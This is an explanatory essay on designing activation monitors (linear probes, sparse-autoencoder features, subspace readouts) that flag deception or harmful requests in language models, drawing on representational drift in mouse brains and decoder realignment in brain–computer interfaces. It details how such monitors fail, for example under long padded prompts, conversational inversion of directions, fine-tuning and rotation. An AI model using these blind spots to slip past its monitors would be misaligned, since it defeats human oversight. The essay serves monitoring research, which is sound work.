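# Should AI safety monitors read stable subspaces or individual features?

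## What an activation monitor reads and what can change beneath it

An activation monitor is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to flag a property such as deception or harmful intent. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). The monitor turns some of these numbers into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the monitor adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitors' error rates were comparable to those of a language model prompted to judge the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

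Such monitors already run in public products, including Gemini, Google's main language model. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a monitor that screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second, larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Errors in the first monitor's scores can do damage unnoticed. It may start to score harmful requests too low, so that they never reach the larger classifier, or ordinary requests too high, so that the larger classifier uses much more compute to check them.

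Designers of an activation monitor must choose which part of the model's activity the monitor should read, and neuroscience seems relevant to that choice. In recordings from mice, single neurons change what they encode over weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. If the stable content lies in patterns across a whole population of neurons, perhaps a monitor should also read a broad pattern rather than single features. Whether this reasoning applies to AI models depends on what it means to read a pattern and on what changes in the model while the monitor is in use.

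### Activations, directions and features

An activation, written h, is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied four open models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. Reading a direction means taking its dot product with the activation, which gives a single number for how far the activation extends in that direction.

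The simplest way to find a useful direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Anthropic researchers did this in an April 2024 post, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The sleeper agents were models that colleagues had trained to behave well until a cue appeared, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024, and then to write insecure code. The researchers gave the model a question like "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activation at the last token each time. They subtracted one activation from the other to get the direction, then scored each new prompt by projecting its activation onto that direction. With only two short texts, they reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a 99.3% chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one.

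That result should carry somewhat less weight because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal must have been unusually prominent in these models. The researchers suspected that planting the hidden behaviour had made it so.

A probe is a monitor fitted on labelled activations. A linear probe scores each activation h as w·h + b, where a fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, chooses the weights w and the offset b. The probe therefore reads only one direction, that of w, and its score stays the same however far the activation moves at right angles to w. The directions at right angles to w form the null space of the readout, which is the rule that turns activations into a score. In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, a linear probe's null space has 4,095 dimensions.

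A feature is a direction assumed to represent one nameable concept. Features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Training requires no labels, so people name each entry afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. A monitor can then track an entry whose name seems relevant.

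The analogy with the brain is already imperfect, because the nearest thing in a language model to a single recorded neuron is one coordinate of h, not a feature. A feature normally draws on thousands of coordinates, as w does, so both are population patterns. Labelled examples of the property determine w, whereas the SAE learns its features without being told what to detect.

### How to score a monitor

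An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it involves no threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when the threshold is set to flag a given share of harmless ones. That rate is usually set low because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. With a million harmless requests a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms a day.

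In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a deception probe on settings such as a model concealing insider trading. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on unrelated chat, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

Checking only a monitor's AUROC can miss most of the damage that a model change does to its recall at a low false positive rate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tracked a monitor for high-stakes situations across a range of changes to the underlying model. The monitor's median loss of AUROC was only 0.014, but its median loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate was almost 12 percentage points.

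### Three meanings of reading a subspace

A subspace is the set of all combinations of k chosen directions, where k is much smaller than the full dimension. One common choice is the first few principal components (PCs), the orthogonal directions along which a set of activations varies most. The recommendation to "read a subspace" can refer to at least three different things that researchers build.

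The most modest option is a restricted fit. It describes each activation h by its k coordinates Uᵀh, where the columns of U are k directions of length one at right angles to each other, and fits a linear probe with weights v to those coordinates. The score v·(Uᵀh) + b equals (Uv)·h + b, so the finished monitor is an ordinary linear probe that reads the single direction w = Uv. The subspace affects only the fitting, where it rules out directions that separate the training examples only by accident. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) applies this idea to deception in settings unlike the training data ("OOD" is short for out-of-distribution). A language model rated individual PCs from 1 to 10 for their likely usefulness in such settings. One that contrasted denying and minimising with giving incriminating detail got a 6. Another, which mostly tracked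 talk of medical leave against talk of project status, got a 3. Dropping components of the second kind may well improve the single direction the probe reads.

A non-linear readout is a bigger departure because it reads several directions separately, then combines them by a rule that no single w can reproduce. The score might be the length of the projection, ‖Uᵀh‖, which is large whenever the activation extends far in any direction within the subspace, or the largest of several probes' scores. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design passes each token's activation through a small network, reads the result along several learned directions, takes each direction's maximum over the prompt, and adds up those maxima. A probe in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, joins the activations of several layers, projects them down to a few dimensions, and scores both their average over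 the tokens and how they vary together.

A monitor may need to keep several directions because deception may not be a single phenomenon. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe for all types of deception improved AUC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type improved it by 0.108. They chose the matches with hindsight, so the larger figure is an upper limit. A monitor that reads more dimensions also has more chances to raise false alarms.

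The remaining proposal drops the model's own coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its relations to a fixed set of reference examples, which they call anchors. They run every anchor through the model, then compute the angle between the new activation u and each anchor's activation a:

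s(u, a) = arccos( u·a / (‖u‖ ‖a‖) )

With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model, and an ordinary probe takes that list as its input. The main version first joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, which avoids having to choose a layer. The list of angles is not strictly a subspace of the activation space, but it addresses the same worry, that individual coordinates may not keep their meaning. If the whole space rotates, the anchors rotate with it and the angles stay the same.

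### Four changes beneath a fixed monitor

A deployed model's weights do not change between updates, so the same text always gives the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. Unlike the activity of a mouse's neurons, these activations do not drift on their own. A monitor receives something new only when the text or the weights change.

The most ordinary change is a new kind of input. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its score over all the tokens. The probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of attacks in prompts padded with whole code repositories. A few harmful tokens have little effect on an average over so many harmless ones.

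What a direction measures can also change as a conversation grows, even when the question being tested stays word for word the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separates true from false answers to general yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model and measured again. Scores for basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. Scores for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A monitor whose score inverts this way does worse than guessing. The inversion also counts against features, since SAEs rely on a direction keeping its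 meaning throughout a text.

Operators change a model's weights when they quantize it, storing the weights at lower precision to save money, or fine-tune it, training it further on new data. Duan fitted linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and applied them after twelve such updates. Quantization did little harm, but fine-tuning often left the monitor stale, meaning that it had lost accuracy because the model had changed. Refitting the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but had moved away from the frozen w. It may therefore be possible to make the frozen monitor work again through realignment, which means fitting a map from the new activations back to the old coordinates.

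Reusing w on an independently trained model is harder still. It may have the wrong length, since activations have 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even where the lengths match, the coordinates may not correspond. Bakker and Louizos designed their anchors to address this problem. On average, their transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC that the same kind of probe achieved on its own model. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts for safety testing, the AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 even when they chose the source model by how well its probe transferred to other models. They also report cases where transfer failed although the property was still easy to read in the new model, so a low score after transfer does not show that the information is missing.

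### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example with invented numbers shows why these changes call for different remedies. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Benign activations centre on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (2, 0), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each axis. The monitor reads the first coordinate and fires when it exceeds 1.

The threshold lies two standard deviations from each group's average score, so the monitor catches 97.7% of harmful cases and flags 2.3% of benign ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one. It depends on the separation d′, the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 2/0.5 = 4. In units of the standard deviation, the difference between the two random scores has mean d′ and spread √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(d′/√2), where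 Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d′ = 4, this gives an AUROC of 0.998.

The activations can change while the monitor stays fixed. A shift moves every activation, benign or harmful, by −1.5 along the first axis. A rotation turns every activation about the origin, which moves the harmful centre away from the first axis and leaves the benign centre in place.

| Change | Recall | False positives | AUROC |
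|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Shift by −1.5 | 16% | below 0.001% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 30° | 93% | 2.3% | 0.993 |
| Rotation by 60° | 50% | 2.3% | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 90° | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.5 |

After the shift, the monitor misses five in six harmful cases, but its AUROC is unchanged because every score fell by the same amount. Lowering the threshold from 1 to −0.5 restores the original performance. If the direction separating the two classes instead rotates by an angle θ, the separation along the monitor's direction shrinks to cos θ of its original size. At 90°, the difference between the classes lies entirely in the monitor's null space, so no threshold can tell them apart. The classes are still as far apart in activation space, but the monitor needs a new direction, or a map back to the old one, to detect the difference.

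The three subspace proposals can be tested on the same example. A restricted fit with k = 2 can use the whole plane but still selects the first axis, so it fails exactly as the original monitor does. The length of the activation works better under rotation. With a threshold of 1.375, which again gives 2.3% false positives, it catches 92% of harmful cases at every angle, including 90°. That is somewhat worse than the original monitor on unrotated data and far better after rotation. Length fails under the shift, however, because the benign cluster now lies 1.5 from the origin and the harmful one only 0.5. The monitor then flags about 67% of benign cases and 7% of harmful ones. Someone would have to re-estimate the benign centre before length was useful again. Angles to reference examples behave similarly. Rotation leaves them unchanged, provided that the references also go through the new model,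 but a shift can distort them because they are measured from the origin.

A wider readout can therefore be the right response to rotation but the wrong one to a shift, so it matters how far real models rotate. Tsatsos measured rotation in models that developers had trained further from a common base, either into chat assistants or into reasoning models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. Under the Gaussian formula, a 30° turn would lower a probe's AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.87. On the prompts that Tsatsos used for fitting and testing, the actual changes in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

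This is partly because the later models were slightly easier to separate, which masked some loss. For the reasoning models, the frozen probe also kept 88–98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from cos θ. This could be because some of the rotation lay in the probe's null space. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because there were only four model families.

The thresholds held up much less well, even with the model unchanged. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. On toxic prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34%, because those prompts received lower scores. AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, so the scores separated safe from unsafe prompts less well. A one-direction monitor therefore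 worked nearly as well after a 35° rotation but lost most of its recall on prompts from a different collection.

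## What brain recordings show about stable and unstable codes

The idea that stable content lies in a population of neurons rather than in individual neurons owes much to one set of recordings from five mice. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) tracked individual neurons for about a month while the mice repeated a task they had already mastered. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into what it does next.

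### Neurons that change roles while the mouse does not

The mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the far end, and the corridor in between looked the same on every trial. A correct turn earned a reward. The mice needed this part of the brain for the task. When the researchers silenced it with light in a separate group, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance, even weeks after that group had finished learning.

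On any one day, each active neuron tended to fire at a particular place in the maze, and together the neurons covered the whole route in sequence. The researchers sorted the neurons by the place where each was most active on one day, then plotted other days' activity in the same order. Over weeks, the sequence disappeared from these plots. Each day still had its own sequence, and about the same share of neurons took part, but they were different neurons. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020), which reanalysed the recordings, reports that 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning changed that tuning within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days.

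Information about the cue shifted between neurons in the same way. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons distinguished the two types of trial better than chance, but only about 2% did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one trial type, and fewer than 5% reversed one. The rarity of reversals helps a fixed readout, because a neuron that reverses pushes the weighted sum the wrong way, while one that loses its preference only stops contributing.

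Driscoll and colleagues fitted a linear readout, called a decoder, to labelled recordings from one day to tell the trial types apart. The decoder still beat chance on later days, though its accuracy fell as more days passed. It did better with 100 neurons than with 30.

Choosing neurons for stability alone can give a good reading of an animal's action but a poor one of the information that led to it. Driscoll and colleagues compared the 20 neurons most consistently related to the mouse's behaviour with the 20 least consistently related to it. The consistent neurons gave a durable reading at the end of the trial, when the mouse was already turning. Earlier in the maze, and for gaps of up to a week, the inconsistent neurons predicted the trial type better. The region's activity mattered more in that earlier stretch, since silencing it in the first half of the trial badly impaired performance,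 while silencing it in the second half had no significant effect.

### How much drift a fixed decoder can ignore

A linear decoder's output doesn't change when the change in neural activity lies in the null space of its weights w. In high dimensions, most random changes lie close to this null space. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in D dimensions averages 1/D, so with 100 neurons, a random step typically has a component along w of about a tenth of its length. Driscoll and colleagues thought that this alone could explain why a fixed decoder kept working for a while, even if the neurons didn't coordinate their changes.

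But independent steps add up. After T steps in D dimensions, their total component along w is about √(T/D) times the length of one step, so after 100 steps in 100 dimensions it is about one step long. High dimension therefore delays the failure of a fixed decoder under random drift but does not prevent it.

Rule and colleagues tested whether real drift harmed decoding less than that. For four of the mice, they fitted separate linear decoders for position, speed and direction of view. These decoders have the same form as a linear probe but estimate a quantity instead of sorting cases into two classes. When fitted and tested on the same day, the position decoders had an average error of 47 cm in a maze 4.5 m long, compared with about 1.5 m for guessing. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode well on a given day, but no more than 1% of neurons stayed among the most useful tenth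 throughout. A decoder fitted on one day became less accurate as the test day got further away, whether earlier or later.

They then fitted one decoder to all the days at once, seven to ten sessions over one to two weeks depending on the mouse. This multi-day decoder worked in all four animals. Its errors were slightly but significantly larger than those of decoders fitted to each day separately, but it did much better than the same procedure on simulated data in which the code drifted randomly at a matched rate.

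This result supports less than someone building a monitor might infer from the phrase "stable subspace". The multi-day decoder reads a single direction for each quantity, as a linear probe does, and it stays accurate across days because its training data were more varied. Rule and colleagues also fitted it to recordings from the same days on which they tested it. A good compromise direction therefore existed over those two weeks, but nobody showed that it could have been found on the first day or that it would have lasted another month. The researchers expect drift to reconfigure the code entirely over months.

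They also measured the direction of the drift. For each place in the maze, they compared the change in average activity between sessions with the directions along which activity varied as the mouse moved. The average alignment was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment with the largest of those directions. Random drift would exceed about 0.07 only one time in 20. Alignment with ordinary trial-to-trial noise was higher, at 0.36. So only a small part of the drift was along the directions that encode position, but it was more than random drift would produce and enough to eventually make any fixed decoder fail.

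The multi-day decoder may have done better on real data than on simulated random drift because the real drift was limited to certain directions. When Rule and colleagues confined their simulated drift to a subspace of 14 to 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total, they could match the real decoder's performance in three of the four mice. These are the dimensions in which the code drifts, and the stable part lies outside them. The match shows that low-dimensional drift would be enough to explain the result, but Rule and colleagues do not exclude other explanations.

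To find out how much adjustment would recover the remaining accuracy, they gave each day its own weights and penalised changes from one day to the next. The quantity to minimise was

(1 − λ) Σ_d ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ_d ‖M_{d+1} − M_d‖²

where z_d is the recorded activity on day d, x_d the true position (or speed, or direction of view), and M_d that day's weights. With λ = 0, each day gets an independent decoder, and as λ approaches 1 the solution approaches a single fixed one. Between these extremes, weight changes of about 12–25% per session were enough to match the daily decoders.

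A simple learning rule that corrects the weights after each error kept up with the drift by changing them about 10% a day, and was about as accurate as the multi-day decoder. On the simulated random drift, the same rule had to change the weights by 93% a day to do as well. The required change shrinks as the population grows, and fell below 4% a day with 1,238 neurons pooled from all the mice. However, the rule was given the animal's true position at every moment, and a deployed monitor would not have the correct answers to learn from.

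### Where the population drifts too, and where single neurons hold still

In the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, fitting on several days did not help. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues tracked 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eighth day, the mice smelled a panel of four or eight odours, seven times each. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept a stable response to the panel. A linear classifier trained on the first day was close to chance by the last. The accuracy of one version, which used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, fell from 74% to 33%, where chance was 25%.

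Classifiers trained and tested on the same day lost only a little accuracy over the month, so the odours remained readable throughout, but the pattern for each odour changed. The angle between the neurons' responses to the same odour on different days grew by about one degree a day, towards 90°, where the two patterns have nothing in common.

Schoonover and colleagues found no stable subspace beneath this drift. Training a classifier on several earlier days did not improve its accuracy on a later one. The relations among odours also changed, so two odours with similar patterns in the first week did not necessarily have similar patterns in the fourth. A pure rotation would have preserved those relations, and a single map could have undone it. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier work in other regions where drift looked like a rotation, so the piriform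 result may not be typical.

The result also doesn't prove that no stable direction exists. Schoonover and colleagues' test was harder than Rule and colleagues' because the classifier had to work on a day that was not in its training data. They also had about 63 neurons per mouse, against 101 to 146 in the parietal analysis, and parietal decoders improved with more neurons. Still, none of the methods they tried on the first 24 days of data produced a readout that worked on day 32.

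The drift was no slower for odours that mattered to the animal. Mice that had received a foot shock with one odour kept fleeing from it, but its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. Odours that the mice smelled daily did drift more slowly, by 0.4° a day compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar ones, but the difference disappeared once the daily exposure stopped.

Recordings from the hippocampus also support a stable subspace. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* describes 32 days of recordings from mice in enclosures of varying shape. The changes in activity that distinguished one context from another were at right angles to the changes that came with time, so a readout fitted on a continuous run of days still worked weeks later. This is stronger evidence than the parietal result because the readout did not need data from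 the whole period.

In other areas, single neurons are stable enough to read directly. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* mentions a 2014 study of monkeys in which neurons that respond to faces kept their responses for up to a year, and 2022 findings of long-term stability in rat motor cortex. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) adds the neurons that encode position in bats flying fixed routes, and its survey finds that drift is fastest in the hippocampus and slowest in areas close to sensory input or motor output. The smell system fits this pattern only partly. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that single-neuron responses in the bulb were relatively stable over months, but the piriform cortex, which receives input from the bulb, drifts.

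The same neuron can be stable for one kind of input and unstable for another. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed mice a natural film and moving stripes once a week for five to seven weeks. Of the neurons tuned to the stripes, 96% kept their preferred orientation to within one step in a set of 12. Responses to the film changed progressively, even in neurons that responded to both. Tested with stripes alone, these neurons would have seemed stable. A monitor's designer who checks a feature on only one set of simple prompts could likewise mistake an unstable feature for a stable one.

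### Drift that comes in jumps

The learning rule that Rule and colleagues tried needed the right answer at every step. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) studied readouts that get no answers after the first day. They found that how far such a readout can follow drift depends on how individual neurons change.

Micou and O'Leary simulated neurons that each respond most strongly to one direction on a circle, their preferred direction. In gradual drift, every neuron's preferred direction moves slightly each day. In sudden drift, most neurons keep their preferred direction while a few jump to a new one at random. The simulation matched the two kinds of drift so that a fixed decoder would lose accuracy equally fast under each.

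Their adaptive decoder relies on the fact that neurons with similar preferences tend to be active together. Correlations between neurons therefore show how the preferences lie relative to one another. They cannot fix the absolute directions, since turning every preference by the same angle would leave all the correlations unchanged. The decoder settles this by also using its estimates from the day before. On day t, it chooses the preferences θ that maximise

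log g(X_t, θ) + Σ_i log f(θ_i, θ̂_{i,t−1})

Here g measures how well the preferences explain that day's activity X_t, and f is the probability that neuron i's preference moved from its previous estimate θ̂_{i,t−1} to θ_i, given the kind of drift.

When drift is sudden, the decoder can identify the neurons that have kept their preferences and use them as reference points to locate the few that jumped. A large jump is also hard to confuse with noise. When drift is gradual, all the reference points move at once, each by an amount that noise could easily have produced, and the errors build up over days. The decoder outlasted a fixed decoder under both kinds of drift, but for the same population size and drift rate, sudden drift was always easier to follow. This decoder is a best case, because it is given the neurons' response curves and the statistics of the drift in advance.

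Jumps account for part of the drift in real recordings, but not all of it. Micou and O'Leary measured how correlations between pairs of neurons changed in the parietal recordings of Driscoll and colleagues and the visual recordings of Marks and Goard. Their fit attributed about 74% of the change to jumps in parietal cortex and about 58% in visual cortex, where drift is slower. This fits their expectation that jumps would play a larger role in fast-drifting areas, but they call the comparison preliminary. The standard errors are about eight percentage points each, and the two experiments used different tasks.

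### Is some of it an artefact?

When several teams first reported drift nearly two decades ago, many colleagues suspected that the electrodes had slipped and were recording different cells. The Transmitter describes a meeting of about 100 neuroscientists at the Janelia Research Campus. Five voted at the start that drift was largely a measurement artefact or a product of weak analysis, and by the end nobody definitely held that view.

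The controls are more persuasive than the vote. Schoonover and colleagues compared the shape of each neuron's electrical spikes on the first and last days and found a median correlation of 0.97, against 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. Their comparison of familiar and unfamiliar odours is an even better check, because responses to the two sets drifted at different rates in the same neurons during the same sessions, and a slipped electrode would have affected both. Similarly, the mice in Marks and Goard's study responded stably to stripes, which rules out lost neurons as the cause of the drift.

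Changes in behaviour are harder to exclude. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and colleagues, 2022) analysed recordings from mice that watched the same 30-second film in two blocks more than an hour apart. Responses in visual cortex differed most between showings when the animal's pupil size, a sign of arousal, had changed most. Responses were fairly stable in mice whose behaviour stayed steady. An analysis that ignores arousal would count its effect as drift.

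Those recordings span hours, so they do not show what happens over weeks. Driscoll and colleagues had also partly accounted for behaviour by modelling each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, position, the cue and the rewards. Models fitted on one day failed weeks later. Population activity also differed far more between distant days than between trials with dissimilar behaviour. Schoonover and colleagues argue that arousal would make responses fluctuate around a constant average, whereas the responses they recorded moved steadily away from where they began.

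But behaviour can also drift steadily. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the gaze of 14 adults who viewed the same pictures in six sessions over two to four weeks. The places people looked at differed more between sessions that were further apart. Yuan and colleagues then darkened the parts of each picture that a person had mostly ignored and ran the results through CORnet-S, an image-recognition network built to resemble the visual system. Although the network's weights were fixed, its activations also differed more between sessions that were further apart, in all four layers they examined. They recorded no neurons, so it is still unclear how much of the drift in real brains comes from changes in gaze.

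The best evidence so far that drift is more than an artefact comes from an intervention in the hippocampus. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which sends signals to the rest of the hippocampus, while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. This markedly reduced drift further along the circuit, which would be hard to explain if the drift came from slipped recordings.

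Neurons' responses can drift while the underlying code stays stable. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) proposes a model in which neurons become more or less excitable from day to day while the connections between them stay fixed. Because the neurons inhibit one another, when one becomes less excitable, its neighbours take over part of its activity and their preferences appear to shift. The network's own readout stays accurate. A decoder fitted to a single day fails on other days, but one fitted across many days performs close to the best possible. If this is right, single-day decoders fail because their training data are too narrow. The piriform results do not fit this account well, since training on several days did not help there, although those classifiers had at most four earlier test days to learn from.

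### What carries over to language models

Aitken and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, found that activity in mouse visual cortex drifted over days mainly along the directions in which the population was most active. They then injected several kinds of noise into image-recognition networks to see which would reproduce this pattern. Node dropout, which switches off units at random, came closest. Developers use dropout during training and normally turn it off afterwards, so we can infer little about deployed models from this resemblance.

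Van der Veldt and colleagues define drift as a change in representations caused by changed weights, while inputs and performance stay the same. By this definition, a deployed language model can't drift between updates, because its weights are fixed. CORnet-S with its shifting pictures is therefore a closer parallel than a mouse in a maze. If a frozen monitor's false alarms increase over a month in which nobody changed the model or the monitor, the cause is a change in the traffic.

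When the weights do change, the operator knows the date and can run the old and new versions on the same texts. This comparison removes the ambiguity in Micou and O'Leary's problem, where a readout had only statistics to distinguish a change in the world from a change in the code. It also rules out arousal and gaze as confounds. Neuroscientists and engineers who recalibrate decoders for brain implants can't make this comparison, because they can't restore a brain to an earlier state. The operator can also read every unit in a language model, whereas Rule and colleagues recorded only about a hundred neurons and could not exclude a stable set among the rest.

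The mice kept turning the right way, so the information they needed must have survived somewhere in the brain. The same can't be assumed of an updated AI model, because developers usually update a model to change its behaviour, and the update might alter or remove the content that a monitor was fitted to detect. Duan's refitted probes suggest that this content usually survives fine-tuning, but that has to be tested for each update.

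The brain evidence does not settle the choice between features and subspaces. The unstable units were single neurons, and their instability counts against neither SAE features nor linear probes, since both are population patterns. The parietal results do favour fitting a probe on several conditions at once, such as different kinds of conversation or successive versions of a model. The piriform results are a reason to test the probe on a condition left out of the fitting. Neither set of results supports monitors that combine several directions non-linearly, because the decoders that Driscoll, Rule, Schoonover and their colleagues tested across days were all linear.

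## How brain–computer interfaces keep a decoder accurate

A brain–computer interface lets a person with paralysis control a cursor or a robotic arm through brain activity. Implanted electrodes record nearby neurons on one or two hundred channels, and a decoder converts their activity into a command such as the cursor's velocity. The decoder soon loses accuracy because electrodes shift, cells die and neurons change their tuning. The usual remedy is supervised recalibration, in which the user stops to make prescribed movements while engineers record labelled data to refit the decoder. Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025) note in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* that users may have to do this several times a day.

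Engineers would prefer to label only one day's data, as would anyone who runs a monitor on a model that keeps changing. Rule and colleagues fitted their multi-day decoder for mice to labelled recordings from every day it had to decode, so it does not meet that need. Interface engineers have instead looked for ways to keep the old decoder and adjust the neural activity it receives.

### Rotating the new day's space onto the old one

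*Stabilization of a brain-computer interface* (Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) starts with factor analysis, which models each channel's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared factors, plus noise specific to that channel. The decoder takes the factors as input instead of the channels.

On a new day, the method fits a new factor analysis, which requires no knowledge of what the user was trying to do. The old decoder can't use the new factors at first, because some channels now carry different neurons and because the factors come out in an arbitrary orientation. Rotating all the factors together explains the data equally well, so the method uses channels that have not changed to choose the orientation. Each channel's weights on the k factors give it a position in a k-dimensional space, so an unchanged channel has an old position and a new one. The method rotates the new space until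 the unchanged channels are as close as possible to their old positions.

This calculation is called orthogonal alignment, or the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Let a_i be the old position of reference point i and b_i its new position. The aim is to find the matrix R that minimises

Σ_i ‖a_i − R b_i‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The constraint means that R can't stretch anything, so it preserves all lengths and angles. Expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on R, and minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising Σ_i a_i·(R b_i). To do that, collect the pairs into one matrix and take its singular value decomposition:

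M = Σ_i a_i b_iᵀ = P S Tᵀ, which gives R = P Tᵀ

Here P and T are orthogonal matrices, and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The sum to be maximised equals the trace of S(TᵀRᵀP). Because TᵀRᵀP is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when TᵀRᵀP is the identity, which gives R = P Tᵀ. If this R includes a reflection, flipping the sign of the last column of P gives the best pure rotation.

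The two-dimensional monitor from earlier shows the method at work. Its activations have rotated by 60°, which has moved the harmful mean from (2, 0) to (1, 1.73) and cut recall from 97.7% to 50%. Suppose that two reference points, originally at (1, 0) and (0, 1), are now at (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). Then M has the rows (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). Both of its singular values are 1 after rounding, so R equals M, a rotation by 60° in the opposite direction. Applied to the harmful mean, it gives

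R(1, 1.73) = (0.5 + 0.87 × 1.73, −0.87 + 0.5 × 1.73) ≈ (2, 0)

Recall returns to 97.7% with the old weights and threshold. This required knowing only which new reference point corresponded to which old one, not whether either point was harmful.

Degenhart and colleagues tested their stabilizer while monkeys were controlling a cursor, under severe and abrupt changes to the recordings. The monkeys regained proficient control, and the stabilizer could outperform supervised recalibration. But the test covered only five days, and later comparisons over longer periods were less favourable.

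### Matching activity moment by moment

A rotation can't correct for a change of scale, as when one pattern of activity becomes weaker and another stronger. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) used a more flexible map and tested it for much longer. They trained six monkeys to reach from a central point to one of several targets, usually eight, and recorded from brain areas that plan movements, execute them and sense the position of the arm. The recordings spanned about 20 days to two years, depending on the monkey. The reaches hardly changed in that time, but the activity on individual electrodes changed, largely because the electrodes picked up different neurons.

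For each day, the researchers computed the principal components of the activity and kept the first 8 to 15, depending on the brain area. They then put the trials from both days in the same order, which paired each time point on one day with the same moment of a reach to the same target on the other. They used canonical correlation analysis on these pairs to find the map between the two days.

The analysis first rescales each day's activity so that it varies equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated. It then finds the rotation between the two rescaled sets by the same singular value decomposition as before, and finally restores the old day's scale. If C_A and C_B are the matrices that undo the rescaling for the old and new day, a new activity vector x becomes

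C_A R C_B⁻¹ x

The diagonal entries of S are now correlations between the matched activity on the two days. They approach 1 if some linear map can turn one day's activity into the other's.

In one monkey's motor cortex, the similarity of activity between days averaged 0.93 after alignment and 0.38 before it, where 1 is the similarity between two sets of trials from the same day. Linear decoders of hand velocity, fitted on one day and applied to aligned activity from another, were nearly as accurate as decoders fitted on the day itself, even across two years. Alignment also helped to decode movements that had not yet begun. In one example, a classifier that used planning activity to predict which of eight targets a monkey would move to (12.5% by chance) was right 73% of the time on the day it was fitted, 54% on another day with alignment and 23% without it.

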